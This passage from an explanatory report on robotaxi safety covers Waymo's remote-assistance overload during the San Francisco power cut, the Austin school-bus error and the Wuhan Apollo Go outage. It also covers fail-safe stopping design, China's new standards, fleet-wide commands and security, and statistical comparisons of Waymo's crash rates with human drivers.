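| From 12:00 pm | Traffic lights start to fail. Waymo reports no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and cars wait longer for answers |
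| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stalled Waymo blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send crews to another fire. A Waymo blocks one of the units that follow |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

Waymo explained the cause within days, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that Saturday, but they also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests for confirmation, and the remote staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without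 a connection can't get an answer even if staff are free.

The company was slower to say how many cars had stopped. At a regulatory conference on 9 January, it claimed that the data were confidential. Three weeks later, it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on after more than 96 percent of these stops. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give the failure rate at dark signals.

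That leaves about 64 stops that ended with someone collecting the car. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four such incidents and thinks it missed others. Waymo cars also blocked seven of the city's public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

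Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. On 8 June, six months before the power cut, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Waymo could therefore already have known that the hotline was unreliable in an emergency.

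The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its staff don't keep records for this purpose, and that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut. Calls to the emergency number rose by about 40 percent that day, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. The delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crews are firmer evidence because the dispatch records include the cause.

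Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there enough information that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo product director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But it wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have more capacity.

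### Why a small staff falls behind

The following example uses invented numbers. A company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute.

**Staff needed = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60**

On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour, which keeps about 8 of the company's 20 assistants busy, so a car hardly ever waits. During a power cut, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, and the company needs 100 assistants.

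At first, about 100 requests arrive every minute and the staff answer 20. If the cars stop until they get an answer, roughly half the fleet is stopped after ten minutes. The queue eventually stops growing only because stopped cars send no new requests. By then about 780 cars are waiting, 20 are getting an answer and 200 are driving. The average wait is 39 minutes.

| Invented case, 1,000 cars | Staff needed | Staff on duty | Cars waiting | Average wait |
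|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request every 2 hours | 8 | 20 | Almost none | Almost none |
| One request every 10 minutes | 100 | 20 | 780 | 39 minutes |
| The same, with twice the staff | 100 | 40 | 560 | 14 minutes |
| The same, but cars settle nine in ten doubts alone | 10 | 20 | Almost none | Almost none |

A small staff can serve a large fleet on most days because the cars run into difficulty at different times. Remote help is weakest when many cars need it at once, as in a power cut. The example simplifies what happened in San Francisco, where many cars got through traffic lights that had lost power without asking for help. Nobody outside Waymo can put real request rates into the formula.

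The last two rows suggest that Waymo responded effectively to its shortage of human help, mainly by making its cars need less of it. Doubling the staff still leaves more than half the cars waiting, while removing most of the requests clears the queue. This approach works for the problem Waymo has already met, but an earthquake could bring blocked streets, gas leaks and evacuation routes, and each would raise different questions. A fleet-wide outage like the one in Wuhan could also leave many cars needing help at once.

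Another remedy is to take cars off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do. Waymo did not suspend its service until about 55 minutes after requests began to surge, and the cars already on the street still needed somewhere to go. A queue also does less harm if the cars wait at the kerb rather than in an intersection, which depends as much on the car's design as on staffing.

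Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), concluded that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote staff. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars get stuck and for how long.

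### When the human gives the wrong answer

Companies respond to worries about remote staff mainly by saying that the vehicle stays in charge. Waymo says its cars can reject a suggestion, and Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is around it. The cyclist example shows how this should work, because the car waited when the assistant's path was briefly unsafe.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active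 signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance, and asks whether the assistant held an American licence or saw outdated images. The lack of an American licence is an unlikely explanation, because the mistake came from one of Waymo's American centres. A delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain much either, because both vehicles were standing still. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered, so their drivers either misread the situation or ignored it. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

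The case shows a limit to the companies' argument. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question, because it sends such questions when its own software cannot settle them. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, but the assistant's answer removed its reason to stay stopped. The assistant effectively made the decision, although the car controlled the driving throughout.

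One mistake doesn't show that remote assistance does more harm than good. Remote staff also help in ways that software can't. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. We can't weigh the good answers against the bad without knowing how many there are of each. Markey asked every company to list the crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

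A company could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. This would probably catch some errors, but double the staff time for each of those requests. Applying the same rule to dark traffic lights would lengthen the queue of requests in the next power cut.

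## What happens when nobody can intervene in time

A remote assistant can help only if the car has a connection and somebody is free to answer. Otherwise the car has to handle the problem itself, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do when something breaks.

### How a car falls back on its own systems

While the car drives, its software keeps checking the sensors, computers, brakes, steering and data link. If a check fails, the car can continue to a suitable stopping place, pull over straight away, or stop in its lane.

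How a car should respond to a failure depends on which of its systems still work. If a robotaxi on an elevated ring road loses only its data link, its sensors, steering and brakes still work, so it can drive to the next exit and park. If a camera fails, the other sensors may cover enough of the road for the car to move slowly to the edge. If the main computer fails, a simple backup may only be able to brake in a straight line. Stopping in the lane is then the least bad option, since a car that can't detect traffic beside it might hit someone if it changes lanes.

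Pulling over therefore takes more working equipment than stopping does, and some of the equipment has already failed. This is why engineers duplicate the most important parts, such as the brakes and steering.

China's new safety standard for automated driving sets a target for where a car should stop. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, said in an interview with 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. A Level 4 car should aim for a safe area clear of traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement. According to EVMagz, a draft of the standard allowed the car to change lanes to get there, with its hazard lights on. Both targets are stricter than the SAE's minimal risk condition, which a car stopped in a lane open to traffic may satisfy.

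Stopping in the lane is especially dangerous on an elevated road, where traffic is fast and passengers have no pavement to step onto. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, two seconds apart, and the first swerves around a stopped robotaxi at the last moment. Until then, the first car blocks the second driver's view of the robotaxi and its hazard lights, so the second driver has only about 44 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 69 metres, and would hit the robotaxi at roughly 66 km/h.

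A car can also keep going when it should stop. The Chinese company Hello began trial robotaxi rides in Zhuzhou in August 2025. That November, one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In December, another caught a pedestrian underneath it, and the service shut down. A rule that cars must keep moving whenever possible would make such failures worse.

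### The Wuhan outage

At around 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the traffic police about Apollo Go robotaxis that had stalled in the road. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of cars with their hazard lights flashing on major roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered around them.

Police said more than 100 robotaxis stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) later gave a range of 80 to 100. The size of the fleet is less certain. The Los Angeles Times says Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, says more than 1,000. If Singh is right, the fault stopped about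 a tenth of the fleet. Baidu has not explained why the fault affected only some of its cars.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. A journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours, and Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers as compensation.

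Another passenger was luckier, because the car stopped after turning a corner. A screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. The passenger reported waiting ten minutes before pressing the SOS button, according to FintecDaily. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out. A third passenger said that the system hung up each time he pressed the button, and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times to get through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

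Police reported no injuries, but there were apparently collisions. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind, and 凤凰网 reports several rear-end crashes involving drivers who couldn't avoid the stopped cars in time, but neither gives an exact count.

The cause is still unclear. Police called it a "system failure" after a preliminary investigation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers, rather than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网 states as fact that the cars lost their link to the cloud, which triggered a minimal-risk stop, but gives no basis for the claim. FintecDaily quotes an industry insider who thought an unexpected event had set off the cars' safety checks.

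Lu's account offers some support for the communication theory. His car moved off the carriageway once the SOS system responded, so it could still drive and had probably stopped because its instructions required it to. But this is one passenger's account, and a fault in the servers or in the cars' own checks could have produced the same result.

Officials promised on 2 April to publish the findings of their investigation. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or described its repairs. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

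Similar but smaller problems had occurred in Wuhan in 2024. FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars stalled and held up traffic in July, and that a map fault led the company to suspend its service in August.

### How China responded

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage. By late April, China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The freeze also applied to companies whose cars had kept running. It lasted about three months. San Vicente reported on 23 July that permits were available again, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

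Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, in three districts away from the busy centre. Riders in one district got cars easily, while riders in another waited a long time for their orders to be accepted. On 18 August the company updated its terms of service to list network failure, communication loss, hacking and power failure as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. The new terms warn passengers about outages but do not protect other drivers from running into a stopped robotaxi.

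China was already writing a mandatory safety standard when the cars stopped. The industry ministry started work on it in 2025 and published a draft in February 2026. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the draft would require a Level 3 car to carry out a minimal-risk strategy if its driver ignored a takeover request. The version that the drafters sent for approval in June went further on remote help. 凤凰网 reports that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must use its own systems to respond sensibly and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

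China has now issued the standard as GB 44721-2026. Regulators approved it on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. Already approved models have until 1 August 2028 to comply, according to News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving*. One of Baidu's Apollo companies and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped draft the standard, as Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) notes.

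The standard also requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. In Wuhan, a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road because it has lost its signal would fail this test, since a competent driver whose phone loses its signal keeps driving.

Shanghai's new measures for test and demonstration vehicles require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). They also require at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. The deadline makes sense for a single broken-down car, but if 100 cars stopped at once, staff would have to make 100 visits through the traffic jam the cars had caused. Extra remote officers could do little for cars that had lost their connection.

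### One fault, many cars

Engineers call an event like the Wuhan outage a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units that would otherwise fail separately. The fault can be in a shared server, mobile network, map or line of code.

Human errors are much more independent of one another. If one driver falls asleep, the driver in the next car usually stays awake. Ice, fog and public holidays make many people drive badly at the same time, but no single fault makes a tenth of a city's drivers stop in the road at once.

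An average doesn't show this difference, as three invented fleets of 1,000 cars illustrate. In the first, each car has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any day, independently of the others. In the second, cars stall only when a shared fault stops them all, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each day. The third is like the second, except that the company splits the cars into ten groups of 100 with separate servers, and each group has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each day.

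| Invented fleet of 1,000 cars | Average stalls in 1,000 days | Average days with no stalls | Likely worst day, if any car stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars fail separately | 1,000 | 368 | 5 or 6 cars |
| One fault stops every car | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 cars |
| Ten groups fail separately | 1,000 | 990 | 100 cars |

Stalls do more harm when they happen together. If every stall did the same harm, the three fleets would do equal harm on average. Suppose the company has ten recovery crews, and each needs an hour per car. They could clear the stalled cars from the first fleet's worst day in an hour, but the second fleet's would take 100 hours, during which the cars would block buses, ambulances and the crews themselves.

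A good record is also weak evidence of the second fleet's safety. The fleet has about a 69 percent chance of getting through a year without a stall, and in such a year it would look safer than the first. Test mileage is weak evidence for the same reason. Global China EV reports that the approval draft of the Chinese standard requires companies to make a structured argument for a system's safety, backed by evidence, instead of citing how far it has driven. In that argument, companies could at least identify what all the cars depend on and what happens when it fails.

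Sharing software also has a large advantage, because the company can correct an error in every car at once. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could change how its cars dealt with blacked-out areas, whereas a city can't retrain its human drivers in a few weeks. A shared system therefore tends to repeat fewer mistakes, but it has a small chance of making a very large one.

Splitting a fleet into separate groups, as in the third row, leaves the average unchanged but limits the harm on the worst day. It also costs money, and it doesn't protect against faults the groups share. For example, ten sets of servers that run the same faulty update will fail together.

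### Security for a connected fleet

The Wuhan police blamed a system failure rather than an attack. But an intruder who gained control of a fleet's servers could deliberately cause a similar event and choose the time and place.

A robotaxi company needs some central control to assign trips, close areas, send software updates and possibly unlock doors or tell cars to stop. Anyone who can issue those commands can reach the whole fleet, whereas someone who steals an ordinary car gets only that car. The person issuing them could be an outside attacker with stolen credentials, a dishonest employee, or an honest employee who mistakenly selects every car in a menu instead of one.

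Local limits reduce what an intruder can do. The most useful is for the car to treat instructions from the company as requests and check them against its own sensors. A command to stop can then mean "find a safe place and stop", so a false command sends the cars to the kerb and leaves the traffic lanes clear. Speed caps on remote driving, such as Tesla's 10 mph limit, also restrict what an intruder could do with that function. A company can send updates to a few cars first, require two people to approve a command to the whole fleet, and give each city separate credentials.

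These limits can also delay or block legitimate orders. If a company discovers that its cars misread a certain kind of barrier, a cautious rollout of the fix leaves some cars with the defect for longer than updating them all that day would. A car that can refuse instructions may refuse a correct one because its sensors are faulty. The limits are probably worth these drawbacks for commands to move, which can hurt someone immediately. For commands to close a road or take a car out of service, speed matters more and a mistake does less harm.

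China already regulates some of this. GB 44495, its mandatory standard for vehicle cyber security, covers external connections, communications, software updates and data. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. In August, four government agencies began a year of inspections that also examine whether companies protect their cloud platforms adequately. Cloud security matters for robotaxis because a poorly protected server can send a harmful order even if the car itself is well protected.

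### What people at the scene can do

When a robotaxi stalls, the people closest to it can do less than they could with an ordinary car. Passengers can usually open the door, press the SOS button or phone for help. In Wuhan, the doors opened, but this helped less in the middle lane of a ring road than on a side street, and officers had to rescue people who weren't locked in. A traffic police officer said that some passengers were afraid to get out and called the police instead, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

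In other emergencies, passengers need to get out quickly. In May 2025 a car from Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, caught fire on a road in Beijing. In August 2025 an Apollo Go robotaxi with a passenger on board fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Nobody was hurt in either case, The Standard reports. Both incidents are reasons to fit robotaxis with doors that open by hand when the car has no power or its software has crashed.

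Firefighters sometimes open a robotaxi's door when nothing is wrong. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep while riding home late from a birthday party in 2025. The next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. From outside, a sleeping passenger can look like an unconscious one, and a robotaxi has no driver who could turn round and check.

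Police and firefighters also need to know that a car won't drive off while they work. After a crash like the one in Zhuzhou, someone may have to reach under the car to help a pedestrian, and a car that seems to be switched off could start moving again. Responders need a quick way to immobilise it that doesn't rely on a hotline, which San Francisco's dispatchers struggled to reach during the power cut. EVMagz reports that the draft Chinese standard would have Level 4 cars yield to emergency services and be able to communicate with the police.

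A responder can in principle drive a stopped driverless car out of the way if it has manual controls and the company has enabled their use. A car without a steering wheel has to move under its own software or by remote command, or wait for people to push or tow it. In a power cut or a network failure, pushing or towing may be the only options.

### Should a company be able to stop every car at once?

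If an update left the cars unable to see cyclists, a fleet-wide stop command could take them all off the road without waiting for each car to detect its own fault. But stopping many cars at once can also create an emergency, as it did in Wuhan.

The right command depends on how dangerous it is for the cars to keep driving. In another invented example, a company finds a defect in 1,000 cars that are all on the road. If they stop where they are, one stop in 200 leads to a crash. Pulling over takes two minutes and returning to the depot takes half an hour, and in both cases the car is safe once it arrives.

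| Command to 1,000 cars | Expected crashes, minor defect (one per 10,000 hours of driving) | Expected crashes, severe defect (one per 10 hours of driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane now | 5 | 5 |
| Pull over within two minutes | 0.003 | 3.3 |
| Return to the depot within half an hour | 0.05 | 50 |

Stopping immediately causes 100 times as many crashes as sending the cars home when the defect is minor, but sending them home causes ten times as many as stopping when it is severe. Pulling over is the best option in both columns, provided the cars are still able to do it and there is enough kerb for all of them. If the defect stopped the cars detecting traffic beside them, pulling over could be the most dangerous choice.

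A single stop button would therefore be a poor design. A company needs several commands, including milder ones such as Waymo's suspension of rides in San Francisco and its withdrawal from freeways. An immediate stop is worth keeping for rare, severe defects, but it should require stricter approval than the other commands.

Governments also want a version of this power. China's draft traffic law, which the legislature published for comment in August 2026, would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend use of an automated system that poses a safety risk. Shanghai requires operators to suspend activity immediately after certain serious crashes. Authorities can apply both rules without stopping cars mid-trip, and they would be wise to say so in the order.

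A stop command also has to reach the cars, usually over the same network that may have failed. Some designers have a car stop whenever it loses contact, so that it can't keep driving beyond the company's control. If 凤凰网 is right about Wuhan, the outage spread in roughly this way, with cars stopping because they lost their connection, though nobody intended them to. The alternative is to let a car continue without a connection, but then the company can't stop it remotely if its software turns out to be dangerous.

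A compromise is to let the car finish its trip, or drive to the nearest safe place, and then take no new passengers until the connection returns. The car would be out of reach for perhaps twenty minutes. The company might discover a severe defect during that time, but this is much less likely than an ordinary network failure.

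## How driverless cars compare with human drivers on safety

A fleet can have a rare, large failure like the Wuhan outage and still crash less often than human drivers on ordinary days. Most of the evidence about ordinary days comes from one company, Waymo, which publishes both its crashes and the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Calculating a crash rate requires both figures.

### Waymo's own figures

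By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
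|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

Waymo shows its intervals only in charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from its published counts and percentages, assuming that crashes are independent chance events. They account for random variation but not for error in the estimate for human drivers. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events, and Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has the police report, so one or two late reports would change the count noticeably.

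Such figures go out of date quickly because the fleet is growing so fast. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reported a 94 percent reduction in serious crashes over 220 million miles to March, which means Waymo added roughly 50 million miles in three months.

Waymo's researchers did this analysis, and the company paid for it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. The largest reduction compared with human drivers was in intersection crashes. The analysis of later miles has not been peer-reviewed, but outsiders can repeat it. Companies must file crash reports with the federal vehicle safety regulator, the reports are public,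 and Waymo lists which ones it counted.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

Human drivers crash more often per mile in dense city centres than in suburbs, and robotaxis do much of their driving in city centres. Suppose that human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 in its centre, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5, the rate human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is a third higher than the city average but 20 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

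Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive by dividing the map into small cells and weighting each cell's human crash rate by the miles its cars drove there. It also raises the human injury figures because, according to a federal estimate, people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Both steps are reasonable, and both make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

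The combined effect is largest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS, the American insurers' institute, uses 1.27 in its own study, less than a fifth of that. Its figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't yet drive, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes.

Even when the figures are combined in the way least favourable to Waymo, its cars have a 55 percent lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all five areas, while the IIHS puts human drivers at 1.49 in the four areas it studied. Waymo's count also includes minor injuries that ordinary drivers would never report. It is therefore much more certain that Waymo has an advantage than how large that advantage is.

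Comparing a robotaxi company's crash rate with the number of crashes per mile among human drivers can make the humans look nearly twice as safe as they are. The company counts how often its own vehicles are in crashes, so the human figure should also count every vehicle involved. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 vehicles per million miles.

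### The insurers' study

The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo because its researchers built their human benchmark separately. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion human miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways. IIHS funded the study, which no journal has yet published. The study still has ties to Waymo, since the company supplied the mileage data and two of the researchers had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff.

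The researchers' main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including trivial scrapes, while human drivers report only some of their crashes. The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. At least two had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Applying the researchers' test reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Only 64 of the 372 passed the test, which lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate. The 95 percent interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 percent.

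Such judgements are subjective, but only large errors would erase the difference. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes that someone would report. For Waymo to match that rate, 139 of the 308 crashes the researchers excluded would have to be ones that someone would report.

The results for individual cities are weaker. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues compared a fleet in the dense city with drivers across the wider region. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 4 percent higher, but this is based on two crashes, and with one fewer it would have been about half the human rate. Waymo's cars also crashed with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from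 about 60 percent fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's later data are better evidence about cyclists, with 9 injury crashes where the company would expect 65 from human drivers.

### What insurance claims add

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare driverless cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of police reports. In a liability claim, somebody else demands payment for damage or injury. The human benchmark came from claims by postcode area, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

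The first study, covering 3.8 million miles, found that driverless cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second, covering 25 million miles, found that they had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that these differences were statistically significant.

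The other comparisons set Waymo's new cars against human-driven cars, many of which are old. The second study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so better brakes and automatic emergency braking explain little of the gap.

Claims reflect blame more closely than crash counts do, since people mostly claim against the driver they think was responsible. But Waymo's cameras record every crash, which may help the company defeat claims that a human driver would have lost. Waymo also took part in the research and published the second study.

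### Why we can't rank the companies

No comparable rate exists for Tesla, Zoox or most other operators. They must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Tesla's robotaxi crash reports are especially easy to misread. The service started in Austin in June 2025, just after the regulator raised the reporting threshold to exclude many minor crashes. Waymo's earlier reports include those crashes, so the two companies' crash counts may cover different events. Some of Tesla's cars have also carried a supervisor, and a fair crash rate would count supervised miles and crashes separately. Companies can redact the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers relied on, and some that the researchers received were entirely blank.

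Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes in their first million unsupervised miles, that would be little evidence that they are safer than human drivers. At the crash rate of human drivers in the IIHS study, a driver would average about 1.5 injury crashes over that distance and have a 22 percent chance of having none.

Waymo's results may not hold for other companies' driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, a natural benchmark because they do the same job. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, and less often than the driverless cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cars with a safety driver had about the same crash rate as the Uber drivers. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one of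 them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The regulator later found that Cruise had failed to report that crash fully, and all these studies depend on honest reports.

When companies withhold their mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files reports, but acknowledges that the method does not measure crash rates. Waymo's data show how misleading the mix can be. Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers do, yet these make up 48 percent of its injury crashes, compared with about 17 percent of those expected from human drivers. The share is higher because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are much further below those of human drivers.

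### Why deaths are hard to compare

People care most about deaths, but the evidence on them is the thinnest because they are rare. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about one over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

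Statisticians have a shortcut for clean records, called the rule of three. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

**e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 2.996, and *r* is about 3 ÷ *n***

If cars drive *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95 percent confident that their true rate of fatal crashes is below 3 ÷ *n* per mile. For Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the limit is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo's cars could therefore have been either much safer or considerably more deadly than human drivers.

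Kalra and Paddock used this approach in *Driving to Safety* (2016), for the research organisation RAND. At the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. At a rate of 1.2, the federal estimate for 2024, the fleet would need 250 million miles. Waymo's fleet now covers that in little more than a year, so the distance is a much smaller obstacle than it looked in 2016.

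Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, but the rule no longer applies to it because one of its cars has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but it was involved in a fatal crash in the same sense as the human drivers in the statistics.

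Once a fleet has been involved in deaths, it needs more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crash involvements in 271 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would have about three, which is too close to six to rule out luck. Showing that the rate was half that of human drivers would take roughly 540 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

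The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city robotaxis because it includes motorways and fast rural roads, where crashes are more often deadly. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

Simulation can help when there are too few deaths for a reliable comparison. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The results depend on Waymo's own model of how other road users would have moved, so they are weaker evidence than real crashes.

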